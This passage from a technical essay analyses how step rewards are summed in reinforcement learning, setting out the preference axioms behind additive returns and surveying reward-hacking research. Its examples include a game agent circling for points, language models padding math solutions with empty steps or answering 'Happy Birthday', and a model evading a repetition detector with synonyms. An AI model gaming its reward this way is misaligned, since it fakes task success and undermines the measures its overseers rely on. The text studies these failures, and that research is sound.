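Designers, and anyone whose comparisons of whole runs are used to train a reward, can use the dry towel case to check their preferences. Suppose the agent has taken Route B and can now collect 1 per step without losing anything. A designer who would rather the agent stopped has the James Dean preference, and should either give it up or admit that those steps aren't worth having. A designer who welcomes the extra steps but wouldn't give up Route B for any number of them holds a view like Parfit's, which simple duration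 neglect doesn't explain. That designer still has to answer the spectrum argument by saying whether two steps at 90 would be better than one at 100, then whether four at 81 would be better than two at 90, and at what point more steps stop making up for the lower reward per step.

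## The assumptions that force an additive return

A designer who has considered the spectrum argument may still prefer Route B to any number of Route A's steps, and so may naturally want to stop adding up rewards. Doing so requires rejecting at least one of a few assumptions about preferences. Together these assumptions imply the plain sum, although none of them is about adding.

Bowling and colleagues state the assumptions as axioms about gambles. A gamble is a list of finite trajectories with a probability for each, and a single certain trajectory also counts. In the table, X, Y and Z are gambles and p is a probability. The expression pX + (1 − p)Y means getting X with probability p and Y otherwise. X ≿ Y means X is at least as good as Y, and X ~ Y means they are equally good.

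| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X | The designer can compare any two gambles, and may be indifferent between them |
| Transitivity | If X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z | Preferences never go round in a circle |
| Independence | X ≿ Y exactly when pX + (1 − p)Z ≿ pY + (1 − p)Z, for p strictly between 0 and 1 | Mixing the same alternative into both gambles doesn't change which is better |
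| Continuity | If X ≿ Y ≿ Z, then pX + (1 − p)Z ~ Y for some p from 0 to 1 | At some odds, a gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in the middle |

Under the independence assumption, for example, if you prefer an apple to a banana, you should also prefer a coin toss between an apple and some chocolate to one between a banana and the same chocolate.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy these four axioms exactly when some utility function u represents them. This function assigns higher utility to preferred gambles, and a gamble's utility is the average of its trajectories' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The axioms don't restrict the utilities u assigns to whole trajectories, so a thousand steps of Route A could have a utility of 2 and Route B a utility of 100.

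### From a coin toss to a sum

The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, is about single steps. Let e be an event, meaning whatever happens in one step, and let e·X be the event e followed by the gamble X. For each event there must be a number γ from 0 to 1 such that, for every X and Y,

1/(1 + γ) (e·X) + γ/(1 + γ) Y ~ 1/(1 + γ) (e·Y) + γ/(1 + γ) X.

At γ = 1 this becomes

½(e·X) + ½Y ~ ½(e·Y) + ½X.

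On each side, e, X and Y each have a 50% chance of happening. The sides differ only in whether X or Y comes after e, and the axiom requires the designer to be indifferent between them.

A per-step reward follows in two lines. Since the utility of a gamble is an average, the general form of the axiom, multiplied through by 1 + γ, gives

u(e·X) + γu(Y) = u(e·Y) + γu(X),

and therefore

u(e·X) − γu(X) = u(e·Y) − γu(Y).

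X appears only on the left and Y only on the right, and the equation holds for every pair. So u(e·X) − γu(X) is the same number whatever X is. Call that number r(e), the reward for e. For any trajectory τ,

u(e·τ) = r(e) + γu(τ).

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when they have a utility function of this form, with u(∅) = 0 for the empty trajectory ∅. In their theorem, γ can vary from event to event, as Pitis proposed.

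If τ is the empty trajectory, the formula reduces to u(e) = r(e). An event's reward is therefore positive exactly when the event happening once is better than nothing happening. The empty trajectory has utility zero, which gives the scale a natural zero that von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities lack. This is why subtracting a constant from every reward can change a ranking.

At γ = 1, n occurrences of e are worth n × r(e). We get the same threshold of R/ε steps for Route A as before, this time without assuming that value adds up over time.

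### Odds and durations

The continuity axiom stops the designer from ranking Route B above every amount of Route A. This seems odd at first, because continuity concerns probabilities, not durations. An agent that maximises the expected value of its single highest reward satisfies all four standard axioms, including continuity, yet ranks Route B above Route A however long Route A is.

Let e and X both be a minor step and let Y be the empty trajectory. Temporal indifference at γ = 1 then implies that a coin toss between two minor steps and none is exactly as good as one minor step for certain. By the same reasoning, a 1/n chance of n minor steps is as good as one for certain, so the designer has to trade length against probability at a fixed rate.

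Continuity then implies that some chance of Route B, with nothing otherwise, is exactly as good as one certain minor step. With rewards of 100 and 1, that chance is 1%. But a 1% chance of 100 minor steps is also as good as one certain minor step. By independence, the break-even chance of 1% therefore means that 100 minor steps must be exactly as good as Route B, and 101 must be better.

### Without continuity, rewards have ranks

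Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, work out what happens to per-step rewards when continuity fails. They start from Hausner's 1954 theorem that preferences satisfying completeness, transitivity and independence still have a utility function, but it may assign each gamble a vector (a list of numbers) instead of a single number. These vectors are compared lexicographically, which means the second numbers matter only if the first are tied.

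For sequences of events, the result depends on what replaces continuity. If preferences satisfy temporal γ-indifference with the same γ for every event, the old formula survives unchanged, u(e·τ) = r(e) + γu(τ), except that r and u are now vectors. A more general version needs only memorylessness, the condition that a past event never changes preferences about what comes next, unless it ends the run and makes the future irrelevant. With two ranks the formula is then

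u₁(e·τ) = r₁(e) + g₁₁u₁(τ)

u₂(e·τ) = r₂(e) + g₂₁u₁(τ) + g₂₂u₂(τ),

where the multipliers g depend on e, and g₁₁ and g₂₂ are positive unless e ends the run, in which case every multiplier is zero. The lower rank can depend on the higher one, but the higher rank can't depend on the lower. The proof uses the fact that putting e in front of every continuation leaves their order unchanged, so u(e·τ) and u(τ) represent the same preferences. Hausner's theorem allows two such utilities to differ only by multipliers of this kind and an added constant, and the constant is the reward.

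For the fork, suppose γ = 1, a minor step has reward (0, 1), and Route B has reward (1, 0). The table is ordered from worst to best.

| Trajectory | Utility |
|---|---|
| One million minor steps | (0, 1,000,000) |
| Route B | (1, 0) |
| Route B, then 1,000 minor steps | (1, 1,000) |
| 101 steps with a reward of (0.01, 0) each | (1.01, 0) |

Route B now outranks any number of minor steps, and an agent that has taken it still has a reason to collect small gains. But rewards still add up within each rank. In the last row, a long run of small amounts of the higher good outranks Route B. If a designer adds a small helpful bonus to the first number, many small gains can again outrank Route B, with the same threshold of R/ε. The spectrum argument also applies, since the first number has to drop to zero somewhere in a graded series of outcomes.

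Additive ranks also rule out having only the weaker form of superiority, in which it might take ten excellent steps to outrank every Route A. If γ = 1 and ten excellent steps outrank any number of minor ones, they outrank 10n minor steps for every n. Dividing both utilities by ten doesn't change their order, so one excellent step outranks n minor steps for every n, which is the stronger form.

Shakerinava and colleagues developed their theory mainly for safety, where the special outcome is infinitely bad. They assume that even the smallest chance of an unsafe outcome makes a gamble worse than any safe one. Two numbers are then enough. The first is minus the probability of the unsafe outcome, and the second counts ordinary reward. For an event that is safe and doesn't end the run,

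u(e·τ) = (u₁(τ), (1 + u₁(τ))r(e) + γ(e)u₂(τ)).

If what follows has a 10% chance of ending unsafely, u₁ is −0.1 and a reward of 1 adds only 0.9 to the second number. In the four-step planning example, the agent starts at a point where going right offers more reward but going left is safer, and it goes left. From another starting point, both directions are equally safe, so it goes right for the reward.

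Most of the theory of planning still holds without the continuity assumption. If the multipliers g₁₁ and g₂₂ are below 1, some fixed, non-random policy is best from every starting state, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. However, the paper offers no new training algorithm, and it acknowledges that goals that truly can't be traded off may be uncommon in practice.

### A tiny chance of the best thing

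These preferences lead to bad decisions under risk. A one-in-a-trillion chance of Route B has utility (10⁻¹², 0), which ranks above (0, n) for every n, so the agent would give up any number of certain minor steps for that chance. And since almost every action slightly changes the chance of eventually reaching Route B, the second number would hardly ever affect the agent's choice.

*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) discusses the same problem for moral absolutism, the view that no amount of good can justify breaking certain duties. If the duty not to kill takes lexicographic priority, people must always do whatever carries the smallest risk of killing someone. Shelly Kagan pictures the result as a person huddled in a corner, afraid to move or breathe loudly.

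One might accept this recklessness about good outcomes in order to avoid the repugnant conclusion. Jacob Nebel argued in 2019 that the conclusion is hard to avoid otherwise, and Barrington sets out his argument. Suppose one prospect guarantees a mediocre life to everyone who might exist, and another gives each of them a tiny chance of a great life and otherwise no life. If the chance is small enough, the guarantee seems better for each person, and if it is better for everyone, it seems better overall. But the guarantee produces a huge mediocre population and the gamble a small, happy one, so the repugnant conclusion follows. Nebel's argument converts the size of a population into each person's odds of existing, much as temporal indifference converted the length of a run into odds.

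Anyone who ranks great lives above any number of mediocre ones therefore has to reject a step in the argument. Nebel considers the reply that even a tiny chance of a great life is better than a guaranteed mediocre one, and calls the resulting decision theory "absurdly reckless". Petra Kosonen suggested in 2021 that we should treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. Each person's chance of a great life is then small enough to ignore, so the guaranteed mediocre life is better for each person. But some people are certain to have great lives, so the gamble can still be better overall.

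Ignoring small probabilities would also stop an agent from chasing a one-in-a-trillion chance of Route B. Barrington objects that what counts as a small probability depends on how finely someone divides the possibilities. Suppose two commanders, Boris and Doris, have an absolute duty not to kill civilians, and each wants to test a missile that has a 0.4% chance of going astray. Both ignore possibilities below 0.3%. If Boris's missile went astray, it would hit a building with 100 people in it, so he can't ignore the risk and mustn't fire. Doris's would hit one of two buildings, with 99 or 101 people in it. Each building has only a 0.2% chance of being hit, so she ignores both possibilities and fires. Better sensors could similarly make a trained agent take risks it would otherwise refuse, by splitting one possibility into several.

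The cut-off can lead to much worse choices when combined with a lexicographic ranking. In Barrington's example, the cut-off is one in a million, welfare ranges from −100 to 100, and lives at 80 or above count as great.

| Possibilities | Prospect A | Prospect Z |
|---|---|---|
| One, with a probability of one in a million | 80 | Just under 80 |
| A million, each slightly less likely than that (99.9% in total) | −100 | 100 |
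| The remaining 0.1% | −100 | Just under 80 |

Someone who ignores everything below the cut-off disregards all million possibilities in the middle row. Among the possibilities that remain, only Prospect A offers a great life, so they choose it, accepting a 99.9999% chance of the worst life and giving up a 99.9% chance of the best. Barrington calls the corresponding result for large populations the Preposterous Conclusion.

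Barrington suggests ruling out acts that are too likely to violate a duty, then maximising expected value among the rest. A designer could similarly require at least a 50% chance of Route B, then maximise the number of small gains. Route A alone never meets this requirement, however long it is, so its small gains can no longer outrank Route B, and tiny chances don't dominate the decision.

But this rule violates independence. The designer prefers Route B for certain to 1,000 minor steps, because only Route B meets the requirement. Suppose each option is then mixed with a 50% chance of Route B. The first option is still Route B for certain, while the second is now an even chance of Route B or 1,000 minor steps. Both meet the requirement and the second has more small gains, so the preference reverses. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example for constrained decision processes, the general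 name for problems of this kind, and show that such problems can also violate continuity. The best policy may have to choose at random, as it does here, and the best fixed policy can depend on where the agent starts.

### Without temporal indifference, rewards need a memory

The remaining option is to keep the four standard axioms and drop temporal indifference. Every trajectory then still has a utility, and it is even possible to write that utility as a sum. Let the reward for event e after history h be the amount by which e raises the utility of the whole:

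r(e; h) = u(h·e) − u(h).

Adding these rewards from the start of a run cancels every intermediate term and leaves the utility of the complete trajectory. Bowling and colleagues point out that this makes the reward hypothesis trivially true but creates a practical problem. The reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, so an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

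Diminishing value, from the last section, is a good example. Suppose the first minor step is worth 1, each later one is worth 99% of the one before, and Route B always adds its full 100. Route B then ranks above Route A, however long Route A is, and the agent still gains by collecting minor steps before or after Route B.

No per-step reward and discount factor can reproduce these preferences, even if the factor depends on the event. For a minor step e, the same γ would have to satisfy u(e·τ) = 1 + γu(τ) for every continuation τ. If Route B comes next, the total is 101, so γ must be 1. If another minor step comes next, the total is 1.99, so γ must be 0.99. The preferences also aren't memoryless. Given a different task always worth 0.5, the designer would at first choose the minor step, but would choose the other task after 100 minor steps, when the next one is worth only 0.37.

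Memory can be necessary even when the designer accepts adding, as in the earlier case of an agent serving objectives with different discount factors. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* gives an example of how badly an agent without memory can do. A step of play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and a step of work is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. A plan's value is the sum of its values for the two objectives.

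| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But an agent that can't remember today faces the same choice tomorrow, plays again, and ends up with the worst plan in the table. The sum of the objectives violates temporal indifference, even though each objective satisfies it. The paper also questions whether preferences between trajectories should satisfy independence at all, since people often judge what happened partly by what else could have happened.

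Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, shows how much structure can survive when preferences depend on the past. The model covers tasks with a fixed, finite number of steps. In simplified notation, the value of getting c now and following a plan f afterwards is

U(h; c, f) = W(h, c, M(h, V)).

V is the uncertain value of what comes next. M turns V into a single number, and W combines that number with c. Both functions can depend on the history h. For an ordinary discounted sum, M is the expected value and W is the current reward plus γ times the value of the future. In the general model, the only requirement on W is that it not decrease when the future gets better, and M needn't be an expected value. Haskell therefore relaxes independence as well as temporal indifference.

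One axiom behind this formula is dynamic consistency, which requires that if one plan for the future is at least as good as another whatever state comes next, it is also at least as good now. A second axiom, weak separability, prevents the current c from changing how the designer ranks risky futures once their values are fixed. The theorem also needs continuity and some technical conditions, including one that requires every risky future to be as good as some available certain one. Under these conditions, the agent can still work out values backwards from the end and has no reason to abandon its own plan, but an event no longer has a fixed reward.

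The agent usually doesn't have to remember everything. Haskell treats two histories as interchangeable if they lead to the same current state, give the same value to every plan, and stay interchangeable after any further step. The group a history belongs to is the least the agent can remember while still allowing a step-by-step calculation. If the actions available to the agent depend only on its current state and group, some policy that uses just this memory is as good as any that uses the full history. When each additional minor step adds less value, the agent only needs to remember how many minor steps it has taken.

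The result depends on what the memory records. In one of Haskell's examples, a person values consumption only by how far it exceeds a habit, a running average of past consumption. If the habit starts at 0.1 and keeps 90% of its old value at each step, repeated minor steps of 1 are worth 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and so on, and their undiscounted total never reaches 9. This limits Route A as intended. But Route B's 100 raises the habit to about 10, so the first minor step after it counts as about −9. A designer who wants the agent to enjoy small gains after an excellent outcome should have the memory count minor steps instead.

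### What the designer gives up

At γ = 1, a designer can't accept all five axioms, hold that one minor step is better than nothing, and still rank Route B above every number of minor steps. Barrington argues for a similar conflict in population ethics. Given modest extra assumptions, the view that some number of great lives is better than any number of mediocre ones is incompatible with separability, which here means we can ignore unaffected people when comparing two outcomes.

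A designer can avoid the conflict by lowering γ or giving minor steps a reward of zero, with the drawbacks already described, or by giving up transitivity or completeness, as some philosophers do in reply to the spectrum argument. A designer who wants none of these can find out which other axiom to reject by considering bets, such as giving up a thousand certain minor steps for a one-in-a-trillion chance of Route B. A designer who would take this bet however small the chance rejects continuity and should use ranked rewards. Most designers would probably refuse. They then accept that some chance of Route B is too small to be worth a minor step, and if they also accept independence, they have to reject temporal indifference.

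One coin toss gives either 1,001 minor steps or none, and another gives either 1,000 or one. Temporal indifference at γ = 1 requires the two bets to be equally good. Anyone who thinks each additional small gain adds less value will prefer the second, because a first minor step then adds more than a thousand-and-first.

Rejecting temporal indifference seems to sacrifice the least for most tasks, because the agent's attitude to risk stays sensible and it may need to remember only a count. But the designer also has to decide when to reset the count. If each minor step is worth 99% of the last, a single run of 1,000 steps is worth just under 100 and ranks below Route B. Two separate runs of 500 are worth about 99 each. If the count resets between runs and the designer adds up their returns, the same 1,000 minor steps are worth almost twice as much as Route B.

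## What trained agents do when every step pays

Designers usually choose a reward for each step without examining their preferences this closely, let the training algorithm add the rewards up, and then watch what the agent does. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known result, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people would think the aim of the game is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. But players score points by hitting targets along the route, and the game doesn't directly reward progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced.

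The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could keep circling and knocking over the same three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. It still scored 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than any boat could by completing the course normally.

Circling the lagoon resembles Route A, but the game had no Route B. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* describes a reward for winning as well as for hitting targets, but OpenAI's account mentions only the targets. If finishing earned nothing, no aggregation rule could have taken it into account. The boat shows how far an agent can exploit a small, repeatable gain, but it isn't evidence that summing rewards is worse than other rules.

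If human players' scores are typical of boats that finish, a finishing bonus worth a little over 20% of such a score would have made finishing the better choice on average, though longer runs would have needed a larger bonus. DeepMind (2020) classes the targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward for steps toward a goal. It notes that shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless the designer derives them from a potential, a score attached to each state.

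### Step scores in mathematical reasoning

Language models can face something closer to the original choice between many small gains and a few excellent outcomes, because their training can combine a reward for each step of a solution with a reward for the final answer. The step rewards come from a process reward model, which scores each intermediate step. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, used one to train small models on mathematics questions, then tested them on benchmarks that included MATH, a set of difficult problems. A correct answer added 5 to the return, and each step added its score, which was between 0 and 1.

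With R = 5 and steps that score 0.9, R/ε is about 5.6, so six steps are worth more than a correct answer.

The trained model wrote more and more steps, and they became shorter and emptier until some were a single word or an emoji. On a problem that asked for the 10th term of a sequence, it began with steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and "Solve", which scored 0.93, and eventually wrote "Step nothing", which scored 0.13. The return was 146.42, almost 30 times the reward for a correct answer. Training included a standard penalty for drifting away from the original model, but it didn't prevent this.

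The process reward model rated "Step nothing" far below the sensible-sounding steps. But a score between 0 and 1 is never negative, so even a step that is almost certainly bad adds something to the return. The 1-to-5 rating scale had the same problem.

Needless steps also score highly because of how the process reward model's training data was labelled. Gao and colleagues had a language model try eight times to complete the solution from each step, and they labelled the step correct if any attempt reached the right answer. A step that repeats earlier work passes this test because it leaves the problem as solvable as it was before. The score is then a reasonable estimate of whether the solution is still on track, but adding it at every step counts the same good prospects many times.

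Accuracy fell sharply. The table gives results for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, the smallest general-purpose model tested, which was trained for five passes through the data.

| Reward used in training | Accuracy on MATH (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 24.90 |
| Correct answer only | 30.58 |
| Correct answer, plus one learned score for the whole solution | 30.57 |
| Correct answer, plus summed step scores | 11.16 after one pass, with further decline later |
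| Correct answer, plus normalised step scores | 29.66 after two passes, 12.36 after five |
| Correct answer, plus clipped step scores | 30.30 |
| Correct answer, plus differences between step scores | 30.68 |
| Correct answer, plus clipped scores and differences | 31.44 |

Clipping subtracts a threshold from every score and replaces any positive result with zero. With a threshold of 0.8, a step that scored 0.93 earns 0 and one that scored 0.13 earns −0.67, so no extra step can raise the return.

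The difference method gives each step its own score minus the next step's score, except that the last step gets no process reward and the one before it keeps its full score. Scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 become rewards of 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0, which add up to 0.9. The intermediate scores cancel, so the total equals the first step's score however long the solution is.

Both methods prevented the collapse, but even the best combination beat the plain reward for correct answers by less than one percentage point. The combination improved on the plain reward by every measure across the six models tested, except for one model's accuracy when it always chose the most likely next word.

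The team also tested some more familiar remedies on correct solutions that they had padded with nonsense steps, a repeated middle step or a repeated final sentence. Subtracting a constant for each step still gave some padded solutions a higher return than the originals, as one would expect if the padding scores more than the constant. Normalising for length failed when they repeated the final sentence often enough.

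### The sum against the minimum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, attribute the problem to adding up the step rewards. They point out that people who use a process reward model to choose between finished solutions usually rank each solution by its lowest step score, while training adds the scores. Their method, PURE, trains on the lowest score instead.

In ordinary training, a step gets credit for the sum of all rewards from that step onwards. In PURE, every step up to and including the worst one gets credit equal to the worst step's score, and later steps get none. PURE approximates this by weighting low scores so heavily that the weighted total comes close to the minimum, which leaves the rest of the training code unchanged.

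The PURE experiments used a process reward model trained on PRM800K, a collection of solutions in which people had marked whether each step was correct. They applied PURE to three base models with three kinds of reward: process rewards alone, a reward of 1 for each correct answer, and both together. In the combined setting, a program could check answers for only about 800 of the 8,000 problems.

Training on the sum collapsed at step 25, with or without rewards for correct answers. By step 80, average accuracy had fallen to around 30%, compared with 39.5% before training. Training on the minimum stayed stable for more than 200 steps and produced the accuracies below. These are averages over five mathematics benchmarks for the best saved version of each model.

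| Base model | Before training | Correct answers only | Process rewards only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

On one benchmark, models trained with process rewards matched the accuracy of answer-only training in about 30% as many training steps.

The minimum clearly did better than the sum, but its advantage over rewarding only correct answers is less certain. The 49.3 average appears to contain a misprint, because the five published scores behind it average 48.3. Most of the lead that the combined reward has with its 53.3 average comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where it scored 82.5 and the answer-only reward scored 60.0. On the other four benchmarks, the combined reward averaged about 46 and the answer-only reward about 45.

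Training on the summed per-step reward also produced a model that planned solutions without carrying them out. When asked to evaluate a trigonometric expression, it wrote seven steps of advice about which identities to apply and never substituted a number.

A nine-step solution from the training data shows how this happens. The first three steps plan the work and the other six carry it out. The planning steps scored well, but several of the later steps had negative scores. Under the sum, the three planning steps received credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while all six solution steps received negative credit. One of those six had scored 0.90, but the negative scores after it outweighed that. The update therefore made the planning steps more likely and the solution steps less likely.

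This failure differs from the padding in Gao and colleagues' experiments because the step scores had a different zero point. In those experiments, step scores were never negative, so an extra step could only add to the return. Cheng and colleagues' process reward model gave bad steps negative scores, so avoiding steps that might go wrong could protect the return. If the nine-step solution had stopped after its plan, its return would have been 2.71 instead of 2.54.

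The minimum gave all nine steps negative credit, with the largest penalty on the first wrong step. But it too would rank the plan alone (0.75) above the full solution (−0.70), so the model still had an incentive to write less. Training on the minimum therefore avoided this failure because of how it assigned negative credit to steps within the solutions the model actually wrote.

### Failures that the minimum didn't prevent

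When trained on process rewards alone, the model eventually began to answer problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The process reward model reads from left to right, so its score for each step doesn't depend on whether anything follows, and it gave these responses high scores. In the run that Cheng and colleagues describe in detail, this started at training step 270, when process rewards rose while the number of correct answers fell sharply. They saw the same behavior in every experiment that relied on process rewards alone. Rewarding correct answers on a tenth of the problems greatly reduced it.

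They traced another failure to the baseline, the amount subtracted from a solution's reward to compare it with other attempts at the same problem. In one version, they subtracted the other attempts' average reward per step from the reward for each step. Suppose two solutions each have a total reward of 0.6 and the average per step is 0.1. A two-step solution loses 0.2 and ends up at 0.4, while a ten-step solution loses 1.0 and ends up at −0.4. The model learned to write one very long step by leaving out the blank lines that the scoring program used to separate steps. As in the comparison of long and short lives, subtracting a constant from every stage changed how the sum ranked different lengths. The team fixed this with a baseline that doesn't grow with the number of steps.

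Repetition could also ruin training on the minimum step reward. When the team doubled the process rewards in the combined setting, training collapsed at step 365, within five updates of the first long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker accepted. They tried giving no reward to solutions flagged by a repetition detector, but the model switched to near-synonyms, which the detector missed. Repeating a step can't raise the minimum, so summing rewards doesn't explain this failure.

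### When step rewards come from human choices

People can also supply step rewards indirectly, by watching two short clips of an agent's behaviour and choosing the better one. A learning algorithm then looks for per-step rewards that explain the choices. The standard method assumes that

P(a person prefers clip 1) = σ(G₁ − G₂),

where G₁ and G₂ are the sums of the learned rewards in the two clips. The function σ turns a large positive difference into a probability near 1 and a large negative difference into one near 0.

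Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, call the sum of rewards in a clip its partial return, and argue that people choosing between clips also consider what is likely to happen next. Suppose a robot on a grid gets a reward of −1 for each step it takes until it reaches a treasure. One clip shows it taking one step away from the treasure, and another shows it taking two steps towards it. The partial returns are −1 and −2, but most people would choose the second clip because the robot ends up closer. Someone who believed that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right might choose the first, so the choice depends on a person's beliefs as well as their goals.

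The bootstrapped return, proposed for this reason, adds to the partial return the reward that the person expects after the clip ends. If people choose by the bootstrapped return but the algorithm fits only the partial return, the learned rewards will include those expectations. For example, a person who cares only about winning at chess will often prefer a clip in which the opponent loses a queen, and the algorithm may learn to treat capturing queens as rewarding in itself. Sutton and Barto warned designers against writing that kind of reward by hand.

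Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove that confusing reward with value can make the learned reward for each state equal its value plus a constant. This happens when every clip shows a single move, both clips in a pair begin in the same state, and there is unlimited data with enough pairs to link all the states. The starting state's reward cancels, so the choice between clips depends only on the values of the states where they end. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value. The automatic labels in Gao and colleagues' experiments led to a similar confusion without any human choices, because they measured whether the solution could still succeed.

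A three-state example shows that even a little confusion can be disastrous. An agent starts in a common state that gives a reward of 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. Leaving takes it to a stepping-stone state that gives −1 per step. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, which gives a large reward M once and sends it back to the common state.

Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. A round trip takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the learned rewards are correct except that the stepping stone earns 5 instead of −1. Under the learned rewards, round trips earn about 1.03 per step and staying on the stepping stone earns 5. The agent therefore stays there forever and receives a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result. Any learned reward above about 0.99 for the stepping stone would have the same effect.

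Replacing the total with a rate wouldn't fix this, because Marklund and colleagues already judge policies by their long-run average reward. The problem arises because the goal is brief and takes a long time to reach again, while the agent can stay on the stepping stone indefinitely. Under the same conditions, Route A beats a Route B that restarts after a long delay.

Marklund and colleagues find a similar pattern in a 2018 study by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key, and completing the level ends the game. The trained agent climbed to the ladder's top rung and stayed there. In *Private Eye*, an agent kept moving left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding. Marklund and colleagues suggest that this behavior had a different cause, a learned reward for almost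 catching the suspect.

If the algorithm fits the bootstrapped return, it can learn the reward and the value as separate functions. Marklund and Van Roy prove that this recovers a reward that matches the person's goals even when the person's beliefs about the environment are wrong. But they assume that rewards accumulated over time represent the person's preferences. The method could therefore help a designer whose learned reward mistakenly includes stepping stones, but not one who values each step of both routes correctly and rejects adding up the values.

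### Bad scores or bad addition

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, explain failures like these without mentioning the sum of rewards. They argue that any practical score compresses a complicated human goal into a simple number, so good and bad behaviour can receive the same score. Training then pushes a model towards whatever gets a high score most easily. For example, they say models tend to write long answers because the reward favours length. In the standard method they describe, a reward model scores the whole answer once, so answers can grow longer even when there are no step rewards to add up.

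We can separate the two explanations by asking which failures would remain if the step scores were accurate. "Happy Birthday" would get a low score as a solution to a mathematics problem, so that failure comes from the scoring. But a correct but needless step would still deserve a high score for correctness, and the model would gain by writing more such steps when step scores are added up. To prevent this, the score would have to measure how much each step contributes to the solution.

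Cheng and colleagues provide the most direct evidence against summing rewards, because they compared the sum and the minimum using the same process reward model. With process rewards alone, switching to the minimum delayed the breakdown from training step 25 to 270. But the switch also changed the size of the rewards, because a sum over many steps can be far larger than any single score. The team partly credits the minimum's stability to its narrower range, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of a bad ranking from the effect of large, erratic updates.

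None of these experiments shows what a trained agent values. Training uses the return to determine which behaviour becomes more likely, but that doesn't mean the finished agent represents the return or tries to increase it. The CoastRunners agent might have learned to seek points, to chase targets or to steer in a circle at that spot. All three would look the same in the original game but would lead to different behaviour if someone moved the targets or stopped awarding points for them.

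Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in new conditions. Wang and colleagues list it as closely related to reward hacking, but it can happen even when the training reward was correct. A trained policy can also fall well short of the highest return available. The model that only planned could probably have raised its total reward by planning until the length limit, but in the published example it stopped after seven steps.

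### From mathematics to long agent tasks

A mathematical solution is also short compared with the tasks that many agents now attempt. Cheng and colleagues limited responses to 8,192 tokens (word fragments), whereas an agent may work on a software project for hours. More steps make it easier for the number of small gains to exceed R/ε. But an agent acting in an environment may be unable to repeat a rewarded step, because an item it has already picked up or a file it has already fixed may offer no second reward.

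Language models are often trained with a single reward at the end of a task, which leaves no step rewards to add up. But in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) find that a single final reward becomes less informative as tasks get longer. Researchers are therefore adding step-level rewards, which makes small gains available in the tasks with the most steps. Chen, Wang and Qu also warn that training and evaluation may share assumptions about what counts as progress. If they do, an evaluation could also count needless steps as progress.

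Step rewards don't have to make runs longer. *ATTNSR* (2026) trains agents with a reward of 0 to 1 for the outcome and an extra amount divided among the earlier steps. Each step's share depends on the model's attention weights, which indicate how strongly later decisions draw on that step. The extra amount is positive if the outcome was better than the recent average and negative if it was worse. Its total size never exceeds 0.25, however many steps the agent takes. If the outcome is either success or failure, every success therefore has a higher return than every failure.

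On ALFWorld's household tasks, this raised the success rate from 91.2% with training on the outcome alone to 97.1%. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, the average score rose from 44.5% to 46.4% and the agent took 29.9% fewer steps. Only the ALFWorld improvement in success remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing three benchmarks. When they divided the extra reward by a step's position instead of by attention, the ALFWorld success rate was 92.3%. That version kept the same scale for the extra reward, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the agent would have taken more steps without a cap.

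## Keeping the sum and changing what is rewarded

Gao and colleagues stopped their models from padding solutions by changing what each step earned, while still adding up the rewards. This kind of repair is practical for engineers because standard training algorithms already maximise a sum. The table shows five such repairs applied to the fork, with a Route A of 1,000 steps.

| What the designer rewards | Route A | Route B | Route B, then 999 minor steps |
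|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, as before | 1,000 | 100 | 1,099 |
| Only the final outcome | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Changes in a score: 1 for minor work, 100 for the excellent outcome | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| The outcome, with penalties but no bonuses for steps | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Every step, minus a cost of 1 | 0 | 99 | 99 |
| The square of each reward | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,999 |

All five repairs rank Route B first, but the last column shows a drawback of most of them. Under the plain sum, an agent that has taken Route B still gains by collecting 1 per step. Squaring keeps that incentive, but the other four repairs remove it because they work by making further minor steps worth nothing.

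### Paying only at the end

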